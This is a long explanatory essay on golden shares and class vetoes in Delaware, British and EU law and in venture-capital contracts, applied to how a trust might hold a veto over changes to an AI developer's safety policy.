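# Golden Shares and Class Vetoes over Corporate Policy Changes

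## What a class veto is

A class veto is a right, attached to one class of a company's shares, to stop the company from taking specified actions. The company may not take those actions without the consent of that class's holders, even if the owners of every other share are in favour. The veto gives its holders only the power to refuse, and they may own almost none of the company's value.

Two forms of class veto have names, the golden share and the protective provision. A golden share is a single share, or a very small class, with a veto over specified actions and little or no economic value. The holder is typically a government, which usually took the share while privatising a state company, as Britain did. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems and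 France's in Thales. A protective provision is a clause in the company's charter that forbids specified actions without the consent of a class, usually the preferred stock that outside investors buy. The two work in much the same way legally, but their holders want them for different reasons. An investor wants to protect money, while a government or a trust may have a non-financial aim.

Delaware law matters most for the AI companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations.

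### Which document outranks which

The rules that govern a Delaware company are ranked. The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the state's company statute, ranks highest, followed by the charter, the founding document that the company files with the state, and then the bylaws, which cover matters such as meetings and officers. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), which the legal-research site Alexi quotes, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, explained that each set of rules must conform to those above it. A bylaw that conflicts with the charter is void, meaning it has no legal effect, and so is a charter provision that conflicts with the statute.

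Board resolutions, the recorded decisions of the directors, rank below bylaws. In *Sinchareonkul*, the bylaws gave one director a tie-breaking vote, which the board used to pass a resolution on royalties. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Hierarchy Of Corporate Legal Principles* (2015) concludes that only the charter can validly grant such a vote. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, the court found a plausible claim that the resolution was invalid along with the bylaw.

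Each document also has its own editors, which is the main reason to care where a rule sits.

Most changes to a company's charter need the approval of both the board and the stockholders. Under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, as must a majority of any class with a right to vote separately, and the company files the result with the state. A few small changes, such as a new company name, need no stockholder vote. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, according to a corporate-law textbook on Open Casebook. Apart from the small changes, directors cannot amend the charter alone, and Morris James' *Court of Chancery Rejects Invalid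 Bylaw And Charter Provisions* reports a 2006 ruling against a charter clause that would have let them.

Stockholders can change the bylaws, and so can the directors if the charter allows it. A board resolution needs only a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, and a later majority can reverse it in the same way.

Contracts fall outside this hierarchy. A company and its counterparty can usually rewrite their agreement whenever both are willing, and they need not publish it. In *Seavitt v. N-able* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery contrasted this with the charter, a public document whose amendment procedure the parties may not replace with their own. A holder can also obtain a veto by contract, as many founders have, but that protection depends on a different body of law.

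By default, the board manages or directs the corporation's business and affairs under Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that some major transactions need stockholder consent as well as board approval. Stockholders have no right to make everyday business decisions, and the courts have stopped them from using bylaws to gain that right. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* describes a 2015 case in which the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove officers, because it would interfere too much with the directors' job.

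However, Section 141(a) makes an exception to board management where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A class veto over business decisions has to fall within this exception, and litigants have disputed the scope of the exception for years.

### Creating a class and counting its vote

Section 151 of the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue several classes of stock and give each one full votes, limited votes or none, along with special rights of almost any kind. The company can write these terms directly into its charter. If the charter already authorises the board to set the terms of new stock, the directors can instead adopt a resolution and file it as a "certificate of designations", which then counts as part of the charter. The second route is faster because stockholders do not have to vote again.

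Section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, makes a class veto possible. It allows a charter to define and limit the powers of the directors and of any class of stockholders, as long as the charter does not conflict with Delaware law. The charter may also require a larger vote of the stock, or of any class, for any corporate action than the statute requires.

In a general vote, the company counts all the voting shares together. Section 212 in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter sets a default of one vote per share, so whoever owns most of the stock decides the outcome. In a class vote, the company counts one class separately, and the proposal needs a majority within that class however other shareholders vote.

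Delaware law grants some class votes automatically. A class votes separately on a charter amendment that would change the number of its authorised shares, change their par value (a nominal amount the charter assigns to each share), or alter the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. This holds even for stock that otherwise has no vote. Companies sometimes overlook the requirement. Troutman (2023) reports a case about a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. The court decided that the SPAC's Class A and Class B common stock were separate classes, so two charter proposals needed a majority vote of Class A on its own.

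But the automatic vote is narrow. In 2022 Fox Corporation and Snap amended their charters to shield their officers from some damages claims. Fox's Class A stock had no vote on most matters, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the amendment did not trigger a class vote, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) recounts. The court reasoned, in the opinion on the Delaware Courts site, that the change did not affect a power, preference or special right of the Class A shares themselves. The statute therefore protects only the terms of a special share, so anyone who wants a say over the company's conduct has to get it written into the charter.

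### One share against a billion

Suppose a company has one billion common shares and one special share, called Class S, which a trust owns. Each share has one vote. The charter states a public purpose for the company, and another clause requires a separate vote of Class S to change that purpose. The board proposes to weaken it. Owners of 999 million common shares vote yes, while the trust and the owners of the remaining million common shares vote no.

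| Count | For | Against | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General vote | 999,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 500,000,001 | Passes with 99.9% |
| Class S vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fails |

The amendment needs both majorities, so it fails. The trust's share is one vote in a billion in the general vote, too few to make a difference, so the trust can block the amendment only through the separate class vote. Buying more common stock doesn't affect that vote, and the amendment would fail even if every common share were voted in favour. It would also fail if the trustees didn't vote, because the statute requires a majority of the class's outstanding stock.

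Could the 99.9% delete the Class S clause first and change the purpose afterwards? Not by an ordinary amendment. Deleting the clause would take away a special right of Class S, which brings in the automatic class vote. In addition, under section 242(b)(4), where a charter requires a greater vote than the statute does, only that same greater vote can alter or repeal the requirement. So the trust can protect its veto with its veto. (An amendment is not the only way to get rid of a share; mergers in particular raise separate problems.)

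In the opposite case, where the trust wants a stronger public purpose and the board does not, the trust can do nothing with this share except wait.

### Five powers that are easy to confuse

People often say that any special share gives its holder "control", a word that covers at least five different powers: to veto an action, to elect directors, to receive notice, to be consulted, and to propose or order action. In a recent Delaware case, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) reviewed an agreement that gave several of these powers to the founders of an insurance business and their co-owners. They made the agreement with the company when it went public in 2018. Their rights came from a contract, not the charter, but the same distinctions apply to both. The rights lasted as long as the group owned at least 10% of the common stock.

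The agreement gave them a veto over mergers, most share issues above $50 million, charter and bylaw amendments, material new lines of business, changes in the size of the board, and significant decisions about the company's most senior officers. They could block any of these actions, but they could not require the company to merge with anyone or to enter any business.

A separate clause let them designate the nominees for a majority of the board, including its chair. The power to choose directors is broader than a veto, since directors can start things as well as stop them. In 2022 the company made the lead founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, and its Class A shares fell more than 21% in a day. A veto alone could not have produced that appointment. The power to choose directors is also less certain than a veto, because directors owe duties to the corporation and all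 its stockholders and may disagree with whoever picked them. Section 141 allows a charter to give a class of stock the right to elect directors, in which case only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Class T stock, which a trust holds, works through the election of directors.

Notice is the right to be told about a proposed change. Stockholders with a vote on a charter amendment, for example, must receive the amendment or a summary of it before the meeting. Holders who receive notice can object in public or go to court, but notice itself does not let them block the change. Consultation also requires the company to hear the holder's views before it decides, though it may then ignore them.

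A single exception can turn a veto into something closer to consultation. In the settlement that Laster approved in June 2026, the insurance company's board gained the right to act without the group's approval whenever it reasonably determined that its legal duties required it. The board would normally have to give the group notice and a chance to be heard first. Laster did not think this made the veto meaningless, because the group could still sue over whether the board's determination was reasonable. Still, having to win a lawsuit to stop the board leaves the group in a weaker position than if its refusal were final.

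A consent right never includes the last power, to propose or order action. A charter can let a named person call a special meeting of stockholders, and it can even transfer some of the board's powers to someone else, but it must do so expressly.

Actual instruments mix these powers. According to Friedman and colleagues, the golden share that U.S. Steel issued to the American government in 2025 carries a list of vetoes and the right to appoint one independent director, but no dividends or other votes.

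### Where an AI safety policy sits

A safety policy is an AI developer's published set of rules on testing, safeguards and the conditions for training or releasing models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best-known examples. Such a policy is ordinarily not part of the charter or bylaws, and it ranks below both. It concerns how the company does its work, which section 141(a) leaves to the board and the managers it supervises. They adopt the policy and, unless some other rule prevents it, can rewrite it without filing anything with the state.

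Stockholders vote on directors, charter amendments and certain large transactions, but not on a policy change such as a lower bar for releasing a model. An unhappy stockholder can oppose the directors at the next election, but by then the model may have been on sale for months. A bylaw that dictated the policy's contents would be open to the objection that defeated the bylaw in *Gorman*.

Under a class veto, the charter requires the board to get a named holder's consent before it loosens a policy. The policy itself stays outside the charter, and the board can otherwise go on editing it. Copying the whole policy into the charter seems a poor solution to pressure from competitors or investors to follow suit, because the board and a majority of stockholders could still agree to loosen it. Every technical correction, including those that tighten the policy, would also need a stockholder vote.

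Recent signs suggest that a charter can give an outside holder that veto. As Laster reads a January 2026 decision about the investment bank Moelis, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a charter could have contained each of eighteen approval rights, over matters as ordinary as the annual budget. None of those rights concerned a safety policy. Whether the veto will last is harder to answer from the statute. The amendment rules strongly protect a single share against a hostile majority, but they cannot make a vague clause cover the right decisions or a reluctant holder refuse.

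## British privatisation golden shares and the European Court rulings

Britain created single-share vetoes on a large scale in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to private investors and wanted to keep foreign or unfriendly buyers from controlling some of them. Ministers still held such shares in 25 companies in 2003, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. The vetoes were sound under British company law, but ministers often chose not to use them. In the 2000s the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled against most of the state vetoes that came before it.

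### How the British share works

Shareholders can ordinarily amend a British company's charter, called its articles of association, by a special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes cast. If a government sells a company and leaves a limit on foreign ownership in the articles, a buyer with enough votes can delete the limit. The special share prevents this by tying the limit to the rights of a class with only one member.

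The articles of Rolls-Royce (2022), which makes aircraft engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, contain a recent example. They create a separate class of one £1 share, which only a minister or someone acting for the Crown may hold. The share has no vote and no claim on profits. If the company closes down, the minister gets the £1 back before any other shareholder gets anything. The minister may attend and speak at general meetings.

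The rules that the government cares about, such as limits on foreign shareholdings and nationality requirements for directors, are elsewhere in the articles. Article 18 lists these rules and treats amending them, removing them or changing their effect as a variation of the special share's rights. A British company can't vary the rights of a class without that class's consent, so any such change needs the minister's written approval. Article 18 also lists itself, so shareholders can't delete the list first and then change the other rules without approval.

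When a change to these rules is treated as a change to the share's own rights, the holder avoids the obstacle that the Fox and Snap stockholders faced in Delaware.

Article 18 also bars the board from selling a material part of the nuclear business, or of the whole group, without the minister's prior written consent. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of net assets or of average profits over three years, and the minister can ask the auditors to settle the figures conclusively. Connected sales count together, so the company can't avoid the veto by splitting a planned sale into smaller ones. Issuing shares in a subsidiary counts as a sale if Rolls-Royce loses control of it, while transfers within the group are exempt. The veto covers only ownership of the nuclear business, so the share gives the minister no say over how the company runs it.

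Some of the terms make the protection easier to give up. When the company wants to change a definition in the articles, the minister has 20 business days to object that the change harms the special share. If he doesn't reply, the company may go ahead. The board and the minister can also agree to suspend or modify most of the listed rules without asking the shareholders. The minister may hand back the share at any time for £1.

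BAA, which owned seven British airports, had an earlier version of Rolls-Royce's special share. The European Court of Justice's *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003) reproduces BAA's 1987 articles, parts of which are almost identical to Rolls-Royce's. BAA needed the transport minister's consent to wind itself up, give up majority voting control of a subsidiary that owned a designated airport, or dispose of such an airport so that the group no longer ran it. Another article stopped almost anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes, and the special share protected that article from amendment.

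### A right that belongs to one shareholder

The golden share design depends on what counts as a class right. The leading case concerned two local newspaper businesses in the north of England. Cumbrian Newspapers acquired 10.67% of the company that published the *Cumberland and Westmorland Herald*, and that company changed its articles to make an outside takeover harder. The new articles gave Cumbrian first refusal over shares in the company. They also let it appoint a director for as long as it held at least 10% of the ordinary shares.

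The Herald company's directors later wanted to cancel these rights by special resolution. They had a plausible argument, because Cumbrian's shares were the same as everyone else's and the articles gave the rights to Cumbrian by name. According to the headnote in ICLR's *Cumbrian Newspapers Group Ltd v Cumberland & Westmorland Herald Newspaper & Printing* (1986), the issue was whether rights not attached to particular shares could be class rights.

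Mr Justice Scott held that Cumbrian's rights were class rights. Cumbrian enjoyed them as a shareholder, so its shares formed a class for as long as it held them, and the company needed its consent to take the rights away. He held that rights given by the articles to someone in another capacity, such as the company's solicitor, do not get this protection.

A golden share is the easier case because the articles attach the rights to the share itself. But Scott's distinction matters for a trust or nonprofit that wants a veto. Under British law, such an organisation should own a share, even a worthless one, because naming an outsider in the articles does not give it a class right.

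### What ministers did with the shares

The first big test came at the end of 1987, when BP bid for Britoil, an oil company the government had privatised earlier in the decade. Britoil's special share was stronger than the later non-voting kind, since it would let the government outvote all the other shareholders if someone took control. The Treasury said at first that it would use this power. BP bought a majority of the shares anyway, and in February 1988 the government agreed not to use it in return for undertakings about Britoil's business in Scotland.

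Jaguar's special share protected a 15% limit on any one shareholding until the end of 1990. In October 1989, when both Ford and General Motors were interested in the carmaker, the trade minister, Nicholas Ridley, announced that the government would give up the protection early if Jaguar's shareholders agreed. Ford and Jaguar agreed on a £1.6 billion takeover within days.

Both shares covered the event that happened, but the government chose to allow the deal rather than use its veto. Britoil's share at least secured some concessions, so a veto can be worth having even when the holder is unwilling to block the deal. However, a bidder who expects the holder to settle will not be deterred.

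Ministers also gave up some golden shares without a takeover bid. The Independent's *BAA under threat if court rules against golden share* notes that the government had voluntarily given up several but kept those in BAE Systems, British Energy and National Grid. Friedman and colleagues still cited Britain's golden share in BAE Systems as an example in 2025.

The newest British golden share came from a takeover rather than a privatisation. In December 2024 the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský's EP Group agreed to give the government one as part of its purchase of Royal Mail's parent company. The UK Government's *Royal Mail remains based in UK in deal to bolster key services* states that, with very limited exceptions, Royal Mail will need permission to move its headquarters, central operations or tax residency out of the country, whoever owns it. ABC News' *UK government approves $4.6-billion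 takeover of Royal Mail by a Czech billionaire* reports that changes of ownership will also need permission, but the government's summary mentions only notice before an onward sale. According to King (2025), in *Royal Mail shareholders approve Křetínský buyout*, 80.06% of the parent's shareholders approved the deal in April 2025.

EP Group made many other promises in a deed, a kind of contract. They cover matters such as six-day delivery of first-class letters, a uniform price, and not taking money out of the business until it passed tests of debt and service quality. Some last only while EP Group is in control, and one, not to sell control of Royal Mail, lasts three years. The golden share covers only matters that an outsider can easily check, such as where the headquarters is. Judging whether a company has weakened an AI safety policy is more like judging whether a postal service has got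 worse, and there is little experience from the British shares of vetoes that depend on such judgements.

In *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018), a study for the European Commission, Oxera expects these vetoes to lower a company's market value, because shareholders lose the chance of a takeover premium and buyers pay more for shares that bring control. This is an inference from how markets generally price votes and takeovers. The Independent reported that BAA's shares rose by less than 2% when the European Court ruled against its golden share. This is a small effect, but investors may have expected the ruling.

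### The European Court's test

The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and buying shares in a company is a movement of capital. In the late 1990s the European Commission, which enforces the treaties, began to challenge golden shares on this ground.

The European Court of Justice first asks whether a state measure is liable to discourage investors from other member states. A measure can do so even if it treats domestic and foreign investors alike. The state can then defend the measure on grounds of public security or some other overriding public interest, but the measure must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary. The Court added in its French judgment that if a measure requires prior approval, the criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and available beforehand, and anyone affected must have a legal remedy.

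On 4 June 2002 the Court applied this test to Belgium and France. Both governments said they needed their golden shares to secure energy supplies in a crisis, and the Court accepted that aim. It upheld the Belgian shares but struck down the French one.

| | Belgium: upheld | France: struck down |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | SNTC (pipelines) and Distrigaz (gas) | Elf-Aquitaine (oil) |
| What the minister could stop | Transfer, pledging or change of use of strategic assets; board decisions contrary to energy policy | Shareholdings above a tenth, a fifth or a third; sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries |
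| How the power worked | The minister could object after notice, or annul a board decision | Prior approval of shareholdings; a right to object to sales of subsidiaries |
| Stated ground | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy guidelines | Protection of the national interest |

In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld the Belgian scheme for several reasons. The companies did not need approval before acting, so the minister had to take the initiative. He had 21 days to object to a transaction. Two non-voting government representatives on the board had four working days to ask him to annul a board decision, and he then had eight more working days to do so. The powers applied only to particular assets and decisions about them. The minister also had to give formal reasons, which the Belgian courts could review.

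The French minister had far wider discretion. Investors could not know in what circumstances he would approve or refuse a holding, and the Court found this lack of precision contrary to legal certainty. France's right to oppose the sale of subsidiaries looked more like the Belgian model because it did not require advance approval, but the Court rejected it because nothing limited the minister's reasons for using it.

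On paper, the two grounds do not differ very much. "The national interest in the energy sector" is also a broad phrase, and the Belgian minister decided for himself whether a transaction harmed it. The Belgian scheme seems to have survived mostly because it covered a short list of assets, set a deadline, and required the minister to explain the decision to a court. Belgium also helped its case by telling the Court that the minister had to give reasons, which the Commission did not contradict. The scheme had no record of abuse, but Belgium had told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used the powers.

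The Commission argued that Belgium could have written precise standards for the companies instead. The Court thought that such standards would probably restrict the companies more than a right to object in specific situations.

### Why BAA's share was not ordinary company law

Britain defended BAA's share differently. It argued that British company law lets any company issue classes of shares with different rights, that BAA's special share was just one more class, and that the state was using private law like any other investor. It also argued that the share didn't restrict access to the market, because BAA had no duty to sell its airports, so a minister's power to block a sale took nothing from buyers. Britain didn't claim that the share protected security or any other public interest.

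The Commission replied that the share did not result from the normal operation of company law. The Airports Act 1986 had given the transport minister the power to approve the new company's articles, with or without changes, so the state had used a public power to give itself a right under private law. In May 2003 the Court agreed. It held that Britain had acted as a public authority, and that the 15% limit affected anyone buying a stake and so could deter investors from other member states.

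The European Court of Justice's press release, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules regulating special shares* (2003), points out that Britain had offered no public-interest defence for the Court to examine. The judgment therefore left open whether a narrower veto over the sale of an airport might have survived. The Law Gazette's *Golden shares* took the result to mean that the standard practice of keeping a golden share was contrary to EU law. That reading is too broad, because the Court had upheld Belgium's golden shares a year earlier.

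In the Spanish case, decided on the same day, the Court applied the test more directly. Spain required prior approval for mergers, closures and major asset sales at several privatised companies. The Court found no sufficient public interest in the tobacco company and the bank. It accepted one for oil, electricity and telephones, but found the government's discretion too wide. The Court also said that the scheme's expiry after ten years did not cure the infringement.

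BAA amended its articles in July 2004 and the government gave up the share. The European Commission then closed its proceedings against Britain, as its notice *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal* reports. A consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. The Commission left Britain's defence shares alone, as Davies had expected in a 2003 commentary on the rulings. The EU rules no longer bound Britain after it left the Union, so they did not prevent the Royal Mail share.

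### State vetoes in private form

Other governments also argued that their vetoes belonged to private law. The Dutch state held special shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG that required its prior approval for very important management decisions. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), the European Court of Justice treated these shares as state measures because the government had decided on them while privatising the companies. The Court accepted that protecting the universal postal service could justify some restriction. But the TPG share also covered decisions unrelated to that service, and the government could use it without giving reasons or following precise criteria, so courts had no basis for reviewing its decisions.

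Volkswagen had no golden share in the strict sense, but a German law of 1960 capped each shareholder's votes at 20%, raised the majority required for important decisions to more than 80%, and gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board. Germany argued that the law merely recorded an earlier agreement about who should own the company. In 2007 the Court held that putting the agreement into legislation was enough to make it a state measure, and ruled against Germany.

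The Court's 2010 ruling on Portugal Telecom came just after the Portuguese government had used its veto. The government held 500 special shares in the company, which could not take certain important decisions without their votes. In June 2010 the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo. Most of the shareholders who voted were in favour, but the government blocked the sale. Just over a week later the Court held that the special shares breached the rules on capital, partly because Portugal had set no specific conditions for their use. By the end of July Telefónica had bought the stake for €7.5 billion. The veto delayed the sale by about a month and may have helped raise the price by €350 million.

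In a later Portuguese case, about the energy company Galp, the European Court of Justice cited a provision of Portugal's company code that bars companies from attaching the right to appoint directors to a category of shares. The state had given itself a right that private investors could not get under the ordinary code, which further weakened the private-law defence.

### Would the rulings reach a private trust?

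These rulings probably would not apply to a trust's veto share that the founders and investors created themselves. In each case the Court attributed the veto to a government, through a statute, the approval of a charter or a decision made during privatisation. A trust that obtains a class of shares under general company law, by agreement with the other owners, has no such link to the state. The Court did not rule on a purely private veto in any of these cases, however, so this is an inference from its reasoning. The answer could change if a member state passed a law requiring an AI company to give a trust a veto. After Volkswagen, the fact that such a law rested on a private agreement would be a weak defence.

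A Delaware company that gives a trust a veto therefore has no duty under these rulings to limit the trust's discretion. The limits are still a useful model because they address objections that a board or investor would probably raise. If the veto covers only specified decisions, the company knows which ones need consent. If the criteria are known in advance, it can plan a change that the trust should accept. A deadline prevents indefinite delay, and written reasons give a court something to review if the two sides disagree.

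Each limit also weakens the holder's power. The Belgian minister lost his right to object after 21 days, but a government ministry has staff to track deadlines. Part-time trustees judging a technical change to a safety policy could easily need longer. If silence counted as consent, as it does for changes to Rolls-Royce's definitions, the company could loosen the policy without persuading the trustees. Rolls-Royce's main vetoes instead require written consent, so a minister who fails to answer has in effect refused.

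## Venture-capital protective provisions and how courts read them

Venture-capital firms buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a profit several years later. They usually take preferred stock, which is repaid ahead of the founders' and employees' common stock when someone buys the company or it closes down. They also negotiate a list of vetoes called protective provisions. Like the British special shares, these vetoes are class rights. But thousands of companies have them and investors do sue over them, so the Delaware courts have had to decide what the wording covers.

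Lawyers usually start from the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body. According to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), the documents have become ubiquitous in the last five years.

### The model list

The September 2023 edition of NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lists ten kinds of action that the company may not take without the preferred stockholders' consent, apart from the exceptions below. Foley & Lardner's review of the October 2025 revision mentions no change to the list.

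| Action | Main options and exceptions | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Winding up, selling, merging or converting the company | A narrower version leaves out sales of the company | Structural |
| Amending the charter or bylaws | May cover only changes that harm the preferred stock | Structural |
| Creating, issuing or reclassifying shares | May exempt shares that rank below the preferred | Structural |
| Changing the number of authorised shares | May exempt shares that rank below the preferred | Structural |
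| Issuing digital tokens | Optional item; directors can approve instead | Operational |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares | Exempts buybacks from departing staff at no more than the original price | Structural |
| Adopting or enlarging an employee share plan | Optional item; directors can approve instead | Mixed |
| Borrowing or pledging assets | May exempt debt below a dollar limit, or debt that directors approve | Operational |
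| Part-owning a subsidiary, or disposing of a subsidiary's shares or main assets | None of note | Structural |
| Changing the size of the board or the directors' votes | Optional item | Structural |

Most of these items concern who owns the company, how its shares rank and who sits on the board. The list doesn't mention the budget, the choice of chief executive or what the company sells. The token item comes closest to a veto over a particular technology. Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update* dates it to the 2020 revision, so the drafters were willing to add a specific activity once investors began to worry about it.

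The consent has to come from the "Requisite Holders". Before an IPO, NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), the model contract that accompanies the charter, defines them as investors with a majority of the preferred stock, or a higher percentage if the parties agree. The company counts all the preferred stock together, as if it had converted into common stock. If one fund has 60% of the preferred and another has 40%, a majority threshold lets the larger fund consent for both, and the smaller one has no veto. Investors in later rounds often want more. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* notes that the list of protective provisions tends to grow as a company raises more money, and that some charters divide it among series of preferred stock, so that the more valuable series control certain decisions alone.

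The editions also differ on when the company needs the investors' consent. The 2020 edition barred the company from either consenting to a merger or carrying one out without it, which left unclear whether the board could vote on a deal before asking the investors. The 2023 edition requires consent only to "effect" the listed acts, so the board can approve a merger first. An optional phrase makes any act without consent void from the start, which affects the remedies a court will give.

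### Approval by the investors' directors

Investors traditionally keep a second list of vetoes outside the charter. Earlier editions of the model investors' rights agreement required board approval for certain business decisions, including approval by one or more directors elected by the preferred stockholders. These decisions were nearly all operational and included hiring, firing or paying senior executives, changing the main line of business, borrowing beyond the approved budget, lending money, dealing with insiders, and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course.

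In effect, investors kept the large structural decisions and left the operational ones to a director who attends board meetings and knows the business. NVCA's notes to the model charter describe director approval as a frequent compromise between a stockholder veto and ordinary board approval. The terms vary: Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval*, a collection of sample clauses, includes one that requires the votes of two-thirds of the preferred directors and another that requires unanimous approval before the company hires an employee's relative.

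A director's approval is a weaker veto than a stockholder's, because the director doesn't owe duties only to the fund that chose her. Stockholders can generally refuse consent for their own economic reasons, and NVCA's notes cite the Court of Chancery's 2012 *Synthes* decision for this point. But a stockholder with enough power over the company may owe duties of its own. The notes also suggest moving some or all of the operational list into the charter, because an investor could then argue that a forbidden act was void or voidable and not just a breach of contract.

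In February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down a founder's contractual vetoes at the investment bank Moelis. The ruling quickly led NVCA to revise its model forms. Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* reports that NVCA made several of the company's promises in the investors' rights agreement subject to the board's fiduciary duties, and moved an investor director's right to sit on board committees into the charter. By October 2025 the model agreement's covenants no longer included the list of matters requiring investor directors' approval. Nixon Peabody, another law firm, includes such approvals among the common terms of these agreements.

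The 2025 agreement covers company policies, which makes it a useful comparison for an AI safety policy. It requires the company to adopt governance policies, such as a code of conduct within 60 days and a cybersecurity policy within 180 days. The company must then keep them in force "unless otherwise determined by the Board of Directors". Material amendments and waivers need board approval, plus any additional vote that the policy itself specifies. By default, then, investors who have a veto over new shares have none over changes to the cybersecurity policy. A policy could require an outside holder's vote for amendments, but a board that can drop the policy altogether could presumably drop that requirement too.

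### Evidence from venture contracts

The best-known study of these contracts, Kaplan and Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), covers the terms of 213 investments that 14 venture-capital firms made in 119 companies up to 1999. About 95% of the financings used convertible preferred stock. The investors controlled the board in roughly a quarter of cases, and in most of the rest neither they nor the founders had a majority.

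The main finding of Kaplan and Strömberg's working paper (2000) was that investors bargain separately over money, votes, board seats and other control rights, and often make these rights depend on how the company performs. Investors get full control if the company does badly, but if it does very well they give up most of their control and keep their share of the profits. Kaplan and Strömberg found this most consistent with theories in which control passes to the investor when results are poor, because a founder may then want to keep going for personal reasons. The study describes what the parties agreed and doesn't test whether having more vetoes makes a company do better.

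In *Venture Capital Contracts* (2022), Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg studied how contract terms affect startups, using thousands of first financing rounds. Good investors and good startups tend to find each other, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of a good match to the contract. They tried to separate these effects by modelling how the two sides meet and bargain. They found that investors use their bargaining power to get terms more favourable to themselves than those that would maximise the startup's value, although a better investor can still leave the founder better off overall. The terms they modelled were mainly equity shares, payout rights and board seats, so the result is only indirect evidence about a list of vetoes.

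### The hold-up problem

Investors can also use vetoes to extract money. In *Agency Costs of Venture Capitalist Control in Startups* (2006), Fried and Ganor argued that preferred stockholders who control a company may favour a quick, safe sale even when continuing the business would be worth more to all shareholders combined.

Suppose investors hold preferred stock that pays them the first $50 million of any sale, or converts into half of the common stock if that is worth more. A buyer offers $50 million today. If the company waits, it has an even chance of selling for $120 million or for $10 million, an average of $65 million. The investors would get $50 million from selling now and either $60 million or $10 million from waiting, an average of $35 million, so they prefer to sell. The founders would get nothing from selling now and an average of $30 million from waiting.

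Fried and Ganor were mainly concerned with boards that investors control. A veto alone can't force a sale, but it can have a similar effect if the company needs cash. The investors can refuse to allow new shares or debt until the founders agree to sell or give them better terms.

Defenders of these contracts reply that founders know about the risk and accept it in return for more money or a higher price. They also argue that founders may avoid an investor who has exploited others. Ewens and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the first argument, since the terms seem to depend on bargaining power as well as efficiency. Reputation probably does less to restrain a firm that is winding down its fund than one that expects to make many more investments.

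Founders can hold up investors too, by threatening to leave with knowledge that the company needs. Kaplan and Strömberg found in a working paper that investors commonly guard against this with non-compete clauses and shares that founders earn over time. Broughman and Fried (2010) studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. Common stockholders sometimes received money that the contracts had promised to preferred stockholders, though the amounts were usually small. This was more likely where common stockholders had more power to obstruct the sale. The ability to demand payment therefore seems to come from the power to block a deal, whichever side has it.

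A trust that holds one share with no claim on profits has no such reason to force a sale. But it could demand concessions for its consent, and it would lose no money by blocking a valuable deal, so investors are likely to ask for a narrow veto.

### Strict construction and the merger cases

Delaware courts treat all shares as equal unless the charter clearly grants a special right. They will not presume such a right or stretch the wording to fit what the holder probably wanted. This approach, called strict construction, has hurt preferred stockholders most in mergers.

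As the Class S example showed, an ordinary amendment can't remove a class's special rights without that class's vote. A merger can also remove those rights, under a different section of the statute, and by default it needs a majority of all the voting stock but no separate class vote. The merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter, or exchange the old shares for shares in another company with a different charter. Delaware courts treat the two sections as independent, so a company that follows the merger rules doesn't also have to satisfy the amendment rules.

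*Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989) arose from Warner's merger with Time. A Chris-Craft subsidiary owned Warner preferred stock, which the merger would exchange for new preferred stock in Time. Warner's charter required a two-thirds class vote for charter amendments that adversely affected the preferred stock and for changes to that stock's rights. The Court of Chancery held that the holders had no class vote on the merger because any harm came from the conversion of their shares, not from an amendment to Warner's charter. The clause resembled the statutory provision for class votes on amendments, and the court read it just as narrowly.

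Nine years later, the company in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* planned to merge into its own shell subsidiary, Xetava. The preferred stockholders would receive Xetava common stock and lose their charter rights. Like Warner's charter, Avatex's required a two-thirds class vote for amendments that would harm the preferred stock, but it added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave the preferred stockholders a vote on the merger. The merger did the same kind of harm as the one in *Warner*, so without those words the Court would have had little reason to depart from that decision.

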